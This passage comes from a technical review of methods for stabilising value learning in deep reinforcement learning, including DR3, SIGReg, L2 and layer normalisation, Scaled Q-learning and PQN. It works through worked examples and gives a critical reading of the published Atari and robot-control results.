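to the TD loss, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and σ_d the smallest. Reducing this difference evens out the spread of the features over the available directions. But with singular values of 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the difference is about 3,600 and comes almost entirely from the largest. Halving every feature brings it down to 900 and leaves the effective rank at 2, so this penalty also falls when features merely shrink.

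On 16 Atari games with 5% of the stored data, the rank penalty improved DQN on every game, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. Online, it produced a median gain of 20.6% for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, but a median loss of 11.5% for DQN itself. The group concluded that the penalty addresses a symptom, not the root cause.

In *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues compared this 14.1% with a median gain of 31.5% for CQL with the new penalty, and called DR3 more than twice as effective. They copied the older figure from the earlier paper instead of running both penalties side by side, so the comparison is indirect. Each study measured its gain against its own CQL runs, and one reports 16 games while the other used 17. A difference in the baselines could account for part of the gap.

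DR3 kept the effective rank from collapsing in CQL and DQN, although its formula does not include rank. With REM, it lowered the effective rank and still improved the scores, so its benefit cannot come only from raising rank.

Other penalties act on different quantities. *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* turns its upper bound on the cosine similarity of successive features into a penalty called BEER, which adapts its control of the rank during training. Shrinking the features does not help satisfy this bound, because cosine similarity ignores length. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) penalises the critic's values instead. The penalty is c times the difference between the value of the policy's chosen action and that of the recorded action. This corrects the critic at the action that the policy update relies on, but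 it does not directly limit how similar successive features become.

### Pushing features toward a Gaussian

A more ambitious approach is to specify the whole distribution of the features. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trains networks whose features follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction ("isotropic"). It uses a penalty called SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025 for learning from unlabelled data.

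Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg works with one-dimensional projections. At each update it draws 16 random directions v and computes z = v·φ for every example in the batch. If z is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², for any frequency t the average of cos(tz) is exp(−σ²t²/2) and the average of sin(tz) is zero. The loss measures how far the batch averages are from these values at eight frequencies. The next update uses new directions, so over time the penalty covers the whole feature space.

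Because the target includes a fixed variance, a network cannot satisfy SIGReg by shrinking its features. However, SIGReg has no term for pairs of successive states, so two successive states could have identical features while the batch as a whole looks Gaussian. SIGReg still offers some protection against divergence. If current and next features both follow the target distribution, their average dot product cannot exceed their average squared length, so it stays below the threshold in the *DR3* non-convergence proposition.

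The group's own argument is about moving targets. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ and b the average of φ times the target. The best output weights at any moment are w* = Σ⁻¹b. As the targets change, w* moves and the actual weights lag behind by an error e. If Σ stays constant, the squared length of this error changes at the rate

−4 eᵀΣe − 2 eᵀΣ⁻¹ḃ

where ḃ is the rate of change of b. The first term always reduces the error, but only slowly in directions where the features vary little. The second can increase it. Suppose two features share a total variance of 2. If each has variance 1, the first term is −4 for an error of length 1 in any direction. If the variances are 1.98 and 0.02, it is only −0.08 in the weaker direction, and the same ḃ has 50 times as much effect there. An equal split gives the best worst case. The argument for a Gaussian shape is that distributions with heavier tails produce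 rare, extreme features that make the second term erratic.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Σ⁻¹ḃ is the speed at which the best weights, w*, move, so the magnification disappears if they move equally fast in both cases. The theorem explains why having even features helps a network follow moving targets, whatever makes them move. But it treats the targets as independent of the weights being trained, so it leaves out the feedback through which an update raises its own target.

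Saheb Pasand and colleagues first tested SIGReg on image classification, reshuffling the labels at intervals. With the common optimiser Adam, it raised accuracy over the course of training from 33% to 50% and cut the share of dormant units from 18.5% to 0.4%. They then added it to PQN, a Q-learning agent that plays 128 copies of a game in parallel. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly and reaches a high final score, rose on 51 of 57 Atari games, by 889% on average and 138% at the median. The average is much higher than the median because some games had very large percentage gains. With PPO, which trains a policy directly and depends less on bootstrapped values, 68% of games improved and the average gain was 25%. SIGReg also helped PPO learn faster and reach higher returns on four simulated robot tasks.

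These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the group tested two penalty strengths on each game and reported the better result. Choosing the better of two noisy results raises the score even if the penalty has no effect, but this is unlikely to produce a median gain of 138%. The penalty improved PQN even though PQN already used layer normalisation.

On a subset of ten games, the group compared SIGReg with several alternatives:

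| Method added to PQN | Games improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg with a Gaussian target | 90% | 305% |
| SIGReg with a heavier-tailed Laplace target | 90% | 234% |
| Keeping the network's weights orthogonal | 90% | 219% |
| Equal variance in all directions, shape left free | 90% | 144% |
| Control of feature length only | 60% | −1% |

Controlling length alone had no effect on PQN's average performance, but every method that spreads features or weights over more directions helped. This supports the idea that direction matters, at least in online training with layer normalisation. The alternatives did not include DR3, so it is unknown how the two penalties compare.

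SIGReg also makes PQN perform worse on some games. On Freeway, where rewards are sparse, performance collapsed completely even though the effective rank rose and fewer units were dormant. Performance also fell on Pitfall and Private Eye, which have sparse rewards, and on the visually simple Bowling and Robotank. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that the penalty's constant pressure on the features interferes with learning when rewards carry little information.

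## Giving every feature vector the same length

L2 normalisation avoids both the tuning and the shrinking features that trouble a penalty such as DR3, by adding one step to the network. The last hidden layer computes a vector h as before, but the network divides h by its length before the final linear layer uses it:

u = h / ‖h‖, Q(s,a) = w·u

Every feature vector now has length 1 whatever the earlier layers do, and there is no coefficient to choose.

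### Values and gradients

The magnitude of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the feature vector has length 1, so |Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖. The earlier layers can no longer raise a value by making the features longer. The network can predict a return of 100 only if the output weights have a length of at least 100.

The gradient changes as well. Without normalisation, the gradient of Q with respect to h is simply w. With normalisation it is

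∇Q = (w − Qu) / ‖h‖

Subtracting Qu removes the radial part of w, the part along h, because lengthening h no longer affects the prediction. The result is divided by ‖h‖ because the same sideways change rotates a long vector less than a short one.

For the earlier toy features h = (1, 2) and weights w = (1, 1), the length is 2.24, u is (0.447, 0.894) and the value is 1.34. Normalisation changes the gradient with respect to h from (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2) / 2.24 = (0.18, −0.09), which is at right angles to h. A step in this direction turns h toward w and raises the value slightly. Once h and w point the same way, the value is ‖w‖ = 1.41 and the gradient is zero. After that, only longer output weights can raise the value.

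Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* that the formula sets no upper limit on the gradient. If h has a length of 0.01, the division multiplies the gradient by 100. They expect little trouble from this because they think gradients explode when the early layers produce large values, and a normalised network does not need large values there.

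### Dot products become cosines

The dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine similarity, which is at most 1, so the features that the output layer uses cannot co-adapt by growing longer. The consequences for convergence follow from simple algebra, which the examples below illustrate. These examples are not published results.

*DR3* includes a proposition that linear TD does not converge if Σφ·φ′ is at least (1/γ)Σ‖φ‖². With N transitions and unit-length features, Σφ·φ′ is at most N and (1/γ)Σ‖φ‖² is N/γ, which is larger because γ < 1, so no dataset can meet the condition.

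When all feature vectors have the same length, an update changes the value being trained at least as much as any other value. In the two-feature example, where γ = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, the TD error grew by 4% per update. After normalisation, the features of the two pairs have a dot product of 0.95. The target therefore rises 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85 times as much as the prediction, and the error shrinks by about 1.5% per update. The same holds for any single transition, because γ times the cosine between the two feature vectors is always below 1.

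In the one-dimensional example, the current feature was 1, the next was 2, the reward was zero, and the weight grew by 8% per step. Normalisation turns both features into 1, as it would any positive number. The TD error becomes 0.9w − w = −0.1w, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1η and the weight shrinks to the correct value of zero. But the two states are now indistinguishable. This is harmless when both true values are zero. If the first transition gave a reward of 1 and the episode then ended without further reward, the true values would be 1 and 0, and no weight could produce both.

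Normalisation loses much less information when there are more features. If each state also has a constant feature of 1 before normalisation, (1, 1) and (2, 1) become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.89, 0.45), which a linear layer can tell apart. Normalisation removes one dimension, the length, out of perhaps several hundred, and the earlier layers can learn to turn a difference in length into a difference in direction.

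L2 normalisation stops feature vectors from growing longer, but it does not push apart vectors that point in similar directions. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, and their values can differ by at most ‖w‖ times this distance, where w is the vector of output weights. At a similarity of 0.9999 the distance is 0.014, so a difference in value of 1 requires ‖w‖ to be at least about 71. Kumar and colleagues found similarities close to 1 on Atari.

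### Unit length does not guarantee convergence

The proposition gives a sufficient condition for failure, so a network that escapes the condition can still diverge. Suppose that γ is 0.9, all rewards are zero and the dataset has two transitions. One starts at a pair with features (0.5, 0.866), the other at a pair with features (0.5, −0.866), and both lead to a pair with features (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1. The two TD errors are

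0.9w₁ − (0.5w₁ + 0.866w₂) = 0.4w₁ − 0.866w₂

0.9w₁ − (0.5w₁ − 0.866w₂) = 0.4w₁ + 0.866w₂

Multiplying each error by its feature vector and adding the results gives the update for one step over the data:

w₁ ← (1 + 0.4η) w₁, w₂ ← (1 − 1.5η) w₂

The second weight shrinks to zero as it should, but the first grows without limit. With η = 0.1, it grows by 4% per step, or about fiftyfold in a hundred steps. The bound |Q| ≤ ‖w‖ still holds, but it doesn't keep the values small because ‖w‖ itself grows. To cap the values, the weights must be limited as well as the features. SimbaV2, a later architecture, does this by normalising both.

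Successive feature vectors here have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. The two current pairs have opposite values for the second feature and 0.5 for the first, while their common successor has 1 for the first. Neither update alone would cause divergence, but together they do, because they cancel along the second feature and reinforce each other along the first.

L2 normalisation makes divergence harder to reach, but training can still diverge if, as in the earlier examples, the data contain no transition whose update corrects the value of the next pair. If the data also contain a transition that starts at (1, 0) and ends the episode with zero reward, its update subtracts ηw₁ from the first weight. The factor for that weight falls to 1 − 0.6η, and training converges.

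These calculations also assume that the features are fixed. In a deep network every layer learns, and the gradients of the earlier layers depend on w and ‖h‖, neither of which the normalisation holds constant. Experiments are needed to show whether it works in practice.

### First uses in robot control

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) introduced the technique to deep reinforcement learning by normalising the last hidden layer of the actor, or policy network, in continuous-control tasks. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this kept the actor's outputs away from the extremes of the tanh function, where gradients vanish. The 2021 study then normalised the critic as well. The normalised critic's values grew steadily during training and generally changed by smaller, more regular amounts than an unnormalised critic's. The researchers suggested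 that the actor benefits from this steadier signal.

Hussing and colleagues applied L2 normalisation to the critic alone and tested it in conditions designed to cause divergence. They collected 1,000 random samples of a simulated task in which a robot finger spins an object, then updated soft actor-critic up to 100,000 times on those samples before collecting more. The values of a standard critic rose drastically, even for state-action pairs in the data, and the agent then needed a long time to unlearn them. With normalisation, the values did not diverge and the agent started learning as soon as it received new data.

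The predicted values were also plausible in size. Their average was roughly a tenth of the undiscounted return, as expected in a task with rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and a γ of 0.99. The normalised network had smaller weights than the standard one, and a large share of their total size was in the last layer, which must set the scale of the values because the feature vectors all have the same length. The experiment is good evidence that L2 normalisation can stop runaway values in a small network, but it did not examine how similar successive features were.

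### Scaled Q-learning

The best-known use of L2 normalisation in offline training is in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, which four of the six *DR3* authors wrote with Xinyang Geng. Their method, Scaled Q-learning, trains a single network to play 40 Atari games from recorded play. All games share the same layers up to the features, and each game has its own linear output layer. The largest network in the main comparison, a ResNet 101, has about 80 million parameters. (ResNets are image-recognition networks with shortcut connections between layers, and the number counts the layers.)

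The group built on CQL and used two datasets, both from DQN agents that had each learned one game. The weaker dataset contains the first 20% of each agent's experience, 400 million transitions in all, and the stronger one contains all 2 billion transitions. The main comparison was with a 200-million-parameter decision transformer, a model that learns by supervised training to predict which action leads to a desired return. The table gives interquartile means of human-normalised scores.

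| Training data | Play in the data | Decision transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| All experience | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

On the weaker data, Scaled Q-learning played much better than the agents it had learned from, while the decision transformer played worse than those agents. Bootstrapping is meant to allow this kind of improvement by combining the good parts of different games into a policy that no recorded agent followed. When the data already contained strong play, the advantage nearly disappeared.

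The average was 77.8%, but results varied widely between games. The network's raw score was higher than the human tester's on 17 of the 40. It scored 351 on Breakout, where the human scored 30.5, and 1.4 on Zaxxon, where the human scored 9,173. The group had the resources for only one run of each main experiment, and the ResNet 101 was still improving slowly when training stopped after 10 million updates.

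The layers that process the image also helped on new games. The group kept them, reinitialised the layers above and trained on 1% of the recorded data for each of five games not among the 40. Scores averaged 45% higher than when the whole network was trained from scratch. But the normalisation layer sits above the transferred part, so this experiment does not test whether the normalised features transfer.

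### Why a layer replaced the penalty

In preliminary runs on some of the games, the larger architecture and a new loss function improved on plain CQL but still did not perform well. The group knew from *DR3* that controlling the features could stabilise training, but they did not want another coefficient to tune, so they divided each feature vector by its length and let gradients pass through the division. They found that this sped up learning and improved performance.

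The paper presents this layer as a way to prevent feature co-adaptation. The division makes co-adaptation through length impossible, but a network with almost identical features for successive states would still meet the constraint. The network's ReLU activations are never negative, so any two of its feature vectors have a cosine similarity between 0 and 1. The group did not report dot products or cosine similarities for the trained networks, so it is unknown whether successive features still pointed the same way.

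The main system, Scaled Q-learning, uses a categorical critic called C51, which predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns, here spaced between −20 and 20. The average predicted return stays within this range with or without normalisation, so the benefit cannot come from bounding the values. The final layer produces a score for each return, which the network converts to a probability. L2 normalisation limits these scores, and so limits how strongly the network can favour one return over another. It may help by keeping the gradients steady or the predictions less extreme, but the experiments do not separate these possibilities.

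### What normalisation contributed

The group tested the layer on six games, using the first 20% of the data. The scores are medians over the games:

| Network | Without L2 normalisation | With L2 normalisation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 34 | 50.9% | 78.0% | 27.1 |
| ResNet 50 | 73.9% | 83.5% | 9.6 |
| ResNet 101 | 80.4% | 98.0% | 17.6 |

All three networks improved with normalisation. The smallest gained most, and its normalised version outperformed a ResNet 50 without normalisation. If larger value networks needed normalisation more, the gain in the last column should rise steadily from top to bottom, but it does not.

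The experiment is too small to support a trend in either direction. A median over six games is the average of the two middle scores, so a change in one or two games can move it by many points. The group gave no error bars, and the difference between 9.6 and 17.6 could easily be chance. All three gains are positive, which is more persuasive, though the three comparisons are not independent because they use the same six games.

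The networks "without normalisation" lacked L2 normalisation but had two other kinds. The ResNets contained group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each example, and layer normalisation followed the first fully connected layer. Three more fully connected layers came after that, so the feature vectors could still become long by the time they reached the output layer. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding L2 normalisation at the end of a network that already had the other two. It cannot show how badly these networks would do with no normalisation, and it may understate the importance of normalisation as a whole.

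Other components had larger measured effects. The next table gives median scores for the ResNet 101 with and without each one.

| Component | Games | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 normalisation | 6 | 80.4% | 98.0% |
| Categorical loss instead of squared error | 40 | 59.5% | 98.9% |
| Learned spatial weights | 40 | 54.9% | 98.9% |
| CQL's penalty on unseen actions | 40 | 11.1% | 98.9% |

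The spatial weights let the network treat features differently according to where on the screen they occur. The results in the first row come from fewer games and weaker data than the others, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, normalisation was one of several useful parts, and removing CQL's penalty hurt performance far more than removing anything else.

The categorical loss helped the larger network more, raising the median by 39.4 points for ResNet 101 and 12.4 for ResNet 50. The group suspected that under squared error, games with large values dominate the gradients of the shared layers. The two losses had performed about equally well on single games, which fits this explanation. But the group had already rescaled the rewards to reduce differences in value between games, and they could not say whether the benefit came from predicting a distribution or from using a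 classification loss.

The architecture affected whether size helped. Scores rose with the number of parameters under both losses for ResNets, but larger networks did worse with IMPALA, a convolutional design common in deep reinforcement learning. The IMPALA scores came from an earlier study by other researchers, so the comparison probably also reflects other differences, including the missing L2 normalisation. Some independent evidence does point to the architecture. In that earlier study, a supervised method built on IMPALA also did worse as the network grew, and bootstrapping cannot explain that decline because the method does not bootstrap.

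### Bounding the first layer instead

More recently, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, constrain the opposite end of the critic, at the output of its first layer. They argue that keeping this output in a fixed range prevents an unusual input from disrupting the later layers. They apply layer normalisation to the output, divide it by the mean absolute value of its entries, multiply by 0.1 and apply tanh, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1.

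The division is closely related to L2 normalisation, but it fixes the sum of the absolute entries instead of the square root of the sum of squares. After the division, tanh mainly affects outliers. An entry of average size is 0.1, which tanh leaves almost unchanged, but tanh reduces an entry twenty times as large from 2 to 0.96.

The group's theorems concern linear value functions on features that have passed through tanh. One shows that tanh lowers an upper bound on the variance of the gradient, but this does not prove that the variance itself falls. Another shows that TD learning converges to a fixed point if each step ends by projecting the weights back into a bounded set. In the diverging example above, that rule would stop the weights at the edge of the set, where the values would be stable but wrong. The theorem that guarantees a unique best solution assumes a penalty on the weights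 and updates that follow the full gradient of the squared error, including the part that runs through the target. Ordinary TD learning omits that part, and the loop that drives divergence depends on its absence.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On 20 easy and medium control tasks, the method outperformed every method it was compared with. It also outperformed SimBa, another architecture for large critics, on 14 humanoid tasks, but did worse than SimBa and a similar system called BRO on seven hard tasks. Removing either tanh or layer normalisation reduced performance, most of all on the hard tasks. However, the full method also includes shortcut connections, less conservative targets and repeated updates on each batch, so its overall scores do not isolate the effect of the fixed-length constraint. Lyu and colleagues did not test the method on purely offline datasets,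 where co-adaptation was first observed.

### L2 normalisation or layer normalisation?

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest comparison of the two techniques in offline training. Its algorithm, ReBRAC, trains an actor and a critic and penalises both for departing from the recorded actions. ReBRAC normally applies layer normalisation between the layers of the critic. Tarasov and colleagues replaced this with what they call feature norm, presumably the L2 normalisation of Scaled Q-learning, which they cite. They tuned both versions over the same settings and ran each ten times on datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark of simulated robots.

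| Tasks | Datasets | Layer normalisation | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (MuJoCo) | 18 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| Robot hand (Adroit), excluding expert data | 8 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

The averages are nearly equal. More than half of the locomotion difference comes from one dataset of random actions by the Walker2d robot, on which layer normalisation scored 18.4 and feature norm 0.0. On AntMaze, each version scored higher on three of the six datasets, and the largest gap was 12 points in favour of feature norm, on a maze where the scores of layer-normalised runs had a standard deviation of 25.

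Using some form of normalisation mattered much more than which form was used. Removing layer normalisation from ReBRAC without replacing it cut the average over all tasks from 72.2 to 38.0, and the AntMaze score from 75.3 to zero. But adding layer normalisation to TD3+BC, the simpler algorithm on which ReBRAC is based, gave 60.2, compared with 58.3 for a tuned version without it. ReBRAC also has deeper networks and, on AntMaze, a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, which makes the target depend more on the network's own prediction. Normalisation seems to have helped more by making these other changes usable than by improving the original algorithm.

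This also helps explain why controlling feature length did not improve PQN on average in the tests by Saheb Pasand and colleagues, since PQN already had layer normalisation. Scaled Q-learning did benefit from adding L2 normalisation to the other kinds it used, perhaps because it had several unnormalised layers just before the output.

In current offline training, layer normalisation throughout the critic has largely replaced both the DR3 penalty and a single L2 division at the end. The change was under way by 2023. Of the seven recent offline algorithms that Tarasov and colleagues surveyed, only two used layer normalisation, and both were recent additions. In the same year, Yue and colleagues compared several regularisers and normalisations and found that layer normalisation kept their measure of self-excitation low and the predicted values stable. They attribute this to how the critic responds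 to actions far from the data, which does not depend only on the length of the final features.

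## How layer normalisation restrains runaway value estimates

Layer normalisation acts inside the critic, usually after the linear step of each hidden layer and before its activation function. L2 normalisation acts only once, just before the output. If a layer computes the numbers h₁, …, h_d for one input, with mean m and standard deviation s, layer normalisation replaces each hᵢ with

gᵢ (hᵢ − m) / s + bᵢ

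The network learns the scale gᵢ and the shift bᵢ. They start at 1 and 0, so at first the result has mean zero and variance one.

In a layer with four units and h = (1, 2, 3, 6), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the normalised values are (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). The normalised vector has length 2, the square root of the number of units, and any other input would give the same length. Doubling every entry of h doesn't change the normalised values, as with L2 normalisation.

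Adding 10 to every entry also changes nothing, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean. Such an offset does change the output of L2 normalisation, and this difference matters for co-adaptation. The vectors (11, 12, 13, 16) and (12, 13, 11, 14) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which L2 normalisation doesn't change because it only divides each vector by its length. Layer normalisation removes their large shared offset and lowers the similarity to 0.60. It can therefore separate vectors that L2 normalisation leaves almost parallel, but only if they are similar because of a shared offset.

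In other respects layer normalisation is the weaker constraint. The network can make its features longer by learning larger scales gᵢ. A ReLU activation after the normalisation also sets negative entries to zero, so the final feature vectors no longer have equal lengths.

### A ceiling on the values of unseen actions

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest explanation of why layer normalisation helps. Its system, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), trains soft actor-critic online, drawing half of every training batch from the agent's own experience and half from an existing dataset. On complex tasks, this mixture made an ordinary critic's values diverge. The group attributed the divergence to targets that use actions missing from the data, for which the critic can predict almost anything.

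Without normalisation, a ReLU network becomes a linear function far from its training data, so its predictions can keep growing with distance. Layer normalisation sets a ceiling. If the learned scale and shift are left out, the normalised vector has length √d, and the ReLU can only shorten it. The final layer multiplies the result by the output weights w, so

|Q(s,a)| ≤ √d ‖w‖

for every state and action, however unusual. Ball and colleagues give the ceiling as ‖w‖, which is correct for a version of layer normalisation that also divides by √d. With 256 units the two differ by a factor of 16, but neither depends on the action.

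The group illustrated this by training small networks on points in a circle of radius 0.5 to predict each point's distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, while those of the network with layer normalisation stayed bounded.

This ceiling is proved for the network, but it does not guarantee that training converges. Training can raise the ceiling by increasing ‖w‖, and the ceiling can be far above the correct values. With 256 units and output weights of length 10, an unseen action could have a predicted value of 160 even if all the values in the data were near 5. In practice, the group claims only that values for unseen actions are unlikely to be much greater than those already in the data.

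The clearest test used three sparse-reward tasks for a simulated robot hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. With the full dataset, removing layer normalisation lowered average performance and made results vary more between runs. With only the 22 expert demonstrations out of 500 recorded trajectories, RLPD still outperformed earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. This fits the explanation, since narrow data leave more actions untried.

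Layer normalisation also allows an online agent to keep exploring. CQL lowers the values of unseen actions, which discourages the agent from trying them. Layer normalisation only caps value estimates, so an untried action can still have a higher estimate than a familiar one, and the agent can try it and learn whether it is better.

### Why an update can move distant values most

While a ceiling limits how large a value can be, the kernel account of Yue and colleagues concerns how values change together. The kernel k measures how much an update at one state-action pair changes the value of another. If x* is the pair that follows x, their self-excitation loop starts when γk(x*, x) exceeds k(x, x). For a whole dataset, they call the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM), and a positive SEEM predicts divergence.

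A small example shows why distant pairs are dangerous. Suppose the last hidden layer turns an input number x into the features (x, 1, 0), and only the output weights learn. An update at x = 1 changes the value at x = 4 by 2.5 times as much as it changes the value at x = 1, and the value at x = 400 by about 200 times as much. If either were the next pair, each update would move its value further than the one being trained. With layer normalisation, the same update changes the values at x = 4 and x = 400 by only 0.69 and 0.50 times as much as at x = 1.

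Yue's group saw the same pattern in a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units. Without normalisation, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) had an effect about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4) as at the updated point. With layer normalisation, the effect was greatest at the updated point and decreased with distance.

The policy worsens the problem because it is trained to choose actions with high estimated values. An unnormalised critic tends to give its highest values to extreme actions, so the policy chooses them and their values enter the targets. In the group's diverging runs on simulated robots, the policy's actions were almost as large as the task allowed and much larger than those in the dataset.

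The group proved that in a two-layer network without normalisation, the kernel between an input x and the same input multiplied by λ grows at least in proportion to λ. They also proved that with layer normalisation, the kernel between x and any point in a given direction stays below a constant, however far away the point is. The kernel stays bounded because layer normalisation divides by the size of the layer's output. Far from the data, this division shrinks the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights as fast as the growing input enlarges it.

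A bounded kernel can still exceed k(x, x)/γ, so the second result does not rule out self-excitation. The limit in the proof also depends on the network's weights, which can grow. Yue and colleagues call the argument an intuitive explanation rather than a rigorous proof, because they expect, but do not prove, that smaller kernel entries reduce the largest eigenvalue.

### Tests with scarce data

The experiments support the kernel account better than the proof does. When the group trained a critic on a Walker2d dataset without a delayed target network, layer normalisation kept SEEM low. Weight decay and dropout, which restrain a network in more general ways, did little better than no regularisation.

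Layer normalisation had a large effect on AntMaze scores. Near the end of training, Diff-QL averaged 29.6 over six datasets from three mazes without layer normalisation and 73.1 with it. Adding a sampling method that favours successful trajectories raised the average to 80.8. The paper's headline comparison is between 29.6 and 80.8, but layer normalisation alone produced about 85% of that gain.

Diff-QL also has a setting that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. On a large maze, a weak setting gave decent scores at first but then led to divergence. A strong setting prevented divergence, but the policy copied the poor play in the data and never got through the maze. Layer normalisation made the weak setting usable.

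The group also trained offline algorithms on random fractions of the usual robot data. Removing transitions breaks up trajectories, so more next states appear only in targets and no update ever corrects their values. With 1% of the data, layer normalisation raised CQL's total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300, and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. With all the data, it made little difference. This is the expected pattern if layer normalisation mainly limits errors at state-action pairs that training never corrects. But CQL's 300 points average only 33 per task, far below the 90 or more that the best algorithms reach with full data.

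Another experiment varied which of the critic's three hidden layers had normalisation:

| Normalised layers | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| First | 0 | 60.2 |
| First and second | 0 | 68 |
| Second and third | 8.3 | 77.1 |
| Third | 17.8 | 65.5 |
| All | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| All, no learned scale or shift | 72.8 | 66.7 |

Normalising only the third layer is enough to impose the ceiling on value estimates that Ball's group described. On the "play" data, this raised the score only to 17.8, compared with 72.7 when all layers were normalised, so the ceiling cannot fully explain the improvement. On the "diverse" data, even normalising only the first layer worked, although the final features could still grow with the later layers' weights. The learned scale and shift made no difference on either dataset, which suggests that they did not learn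 values that bypassed the constraint.

If layer normalisation stops value estimates from driving each other up, it might also replace the target network, which is meant to slow that feedback. Yue's group tested this in online training on the Hopper and Walker robots. Soft actor-critic without a target network scored close to zero, but adding layer normalisation brought it level with the standard version, which uses a target network.

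### A convergence theorem for wide networks

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that a normalised network can converge without a target network, even with off-policy data. They ask whether the average TD update always points back toward a fixed point, a setting of the weights at which the average update is zero. For this to hold, the sum of two terms must be negative for every direction v in which the weights might be displaced.

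The off-policy term is the average of γab − b², where b is the change in the current value when the weights move slightly in direction v, and a is the change in the next value. With on-policy data, the current and next pairs have the same distribution, so the average of ab cannot exceed the average of b², and the term cannot be positive when γ is below 1. With off-policy data, the next value can change much more than the current one, as in the instability described earlier, so the term can be positive and arbitrarily large.

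The nonlinear term is the average of the TD error times the curvature of the value function in direction v. This term is zero for a linear critic, which has no curvature, but it can be large and positive for a neural network.

Gallici's group bounded both terms for a network with one hidden layer of k units, using the version of layer normalisation that also divides by √k:

- The nonlinear term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so a network with 100 times as many units has a bound one tenth as large. Researchers already knew that curvature vanishes in very wide networks, and the group showed that layer normalisation preserves this property.
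- The off-policy term does not vanish, but in a very wide network it cannot exceed γ²/4 for a displacement of length 1 in the output weights. (This assumes that the activation after the normalisation has a slope of at most 1.) Greater width alone could not give this bound, because linear critics can diverge off-policy too.

The bound γ²/4 comes from maximising γab − b² over b. For a given a, the maximum is (γa/2)², reached at b = γa/2. Normalised features have a length of at most 1, so |a| ≤ 1 and the maximum is at most γ²/4. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.245.

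The remaining off-policy term can cause actual divergence. In the earlier example with unit-length features (0.5, 0.866), (0.5, −0.866) and (1, 0), the first output weight grew without limit. The off-policy term in that example is 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.2025 for γ = 0.9. Layer normalisation does not rule out the example, because three normalised units can represent the same three vectors.

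The theorem therefore adds L2 regularisation, which pulls the weights toward zero. (This is different from L2 normalisation, which rescales features.) If the pull on the output weights is slightly stronger than γ²/4, and the other weights are also regularised, even weakly, then every sufficiently wide network meets the stability condition. TD learning then converges to a fixed point as the step size decreases over time. The proof assumes that all weights stay within a bounded set and that the activations are smooth, which excludes ReLU. It does not specify how wide the network must be.

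Regularisation of this strength would badly distort the values. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.99 and the state's feature vector has length 1. The correct value is 100, but with this regularisation each update balances 1 − 0.01Q against a pull of 0.245Q, so the prediction settles at 1/0.255, or about 4. Gallici and colleagues recommend using L2 regularisation only when layer normalisation fails on its own, and at first only on the last layer. The guarantee that Settai's group proves for noisy TD learning also depends on a penalty that biases the values.

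On Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed in 1995 to make off-policy TD learning diverge, combining layer normalisation with L2 regularisation led to convergence. Layer normalisation contributed most of the improvement, and adding a small amount of L2 regularisation was enough to reach convergence. L2 regularisation alone made relatively little difference. The group used no L2 regularisation in all their other experiments, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

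### Q-learning without a target network or large memory

The theorem led the group to build PQN (parallelised Q-network), the agent that Saheb Pasand's group later combined with SIGReg. PQN learns from experience it has just collected in parallel games, without a target network or a large memory of past play.

On a standard selection of ten Atari games, PQN outperformed PPO and trained in one hour instead of 2.5. It also outperformed two improved versions of DQN after the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient updates compared with their 12.5 million. On the full set of 57 games, it reached human-level scores on 40. It needed an extra 100 million frames to match Rainbow's median score, but was about 50 times faster in real time. Removing layer normalisation made scores on the ten games considerably worse.

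PQN shows that Q-learning can work well without a target network, but parts of its design other than layer normalisation also reduce the need for one. Its targets combine the real rewards from several steps with the network's own predictions, in proportions set by λ. At λ = 0 the target is the ordinary one-step target. On the ten games, λ = 0.65 performed best by a wide margin, and it makes the targets depend less on bootstrapping than one-step targets do. PQN also collects data using its current policy plus some random exploration, so its data are much closer to on-policy than a fixed dataset is.

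Dropping the memory mainly made training faster. A version of PQN that kept a million past experiences reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

### Many updates on little data

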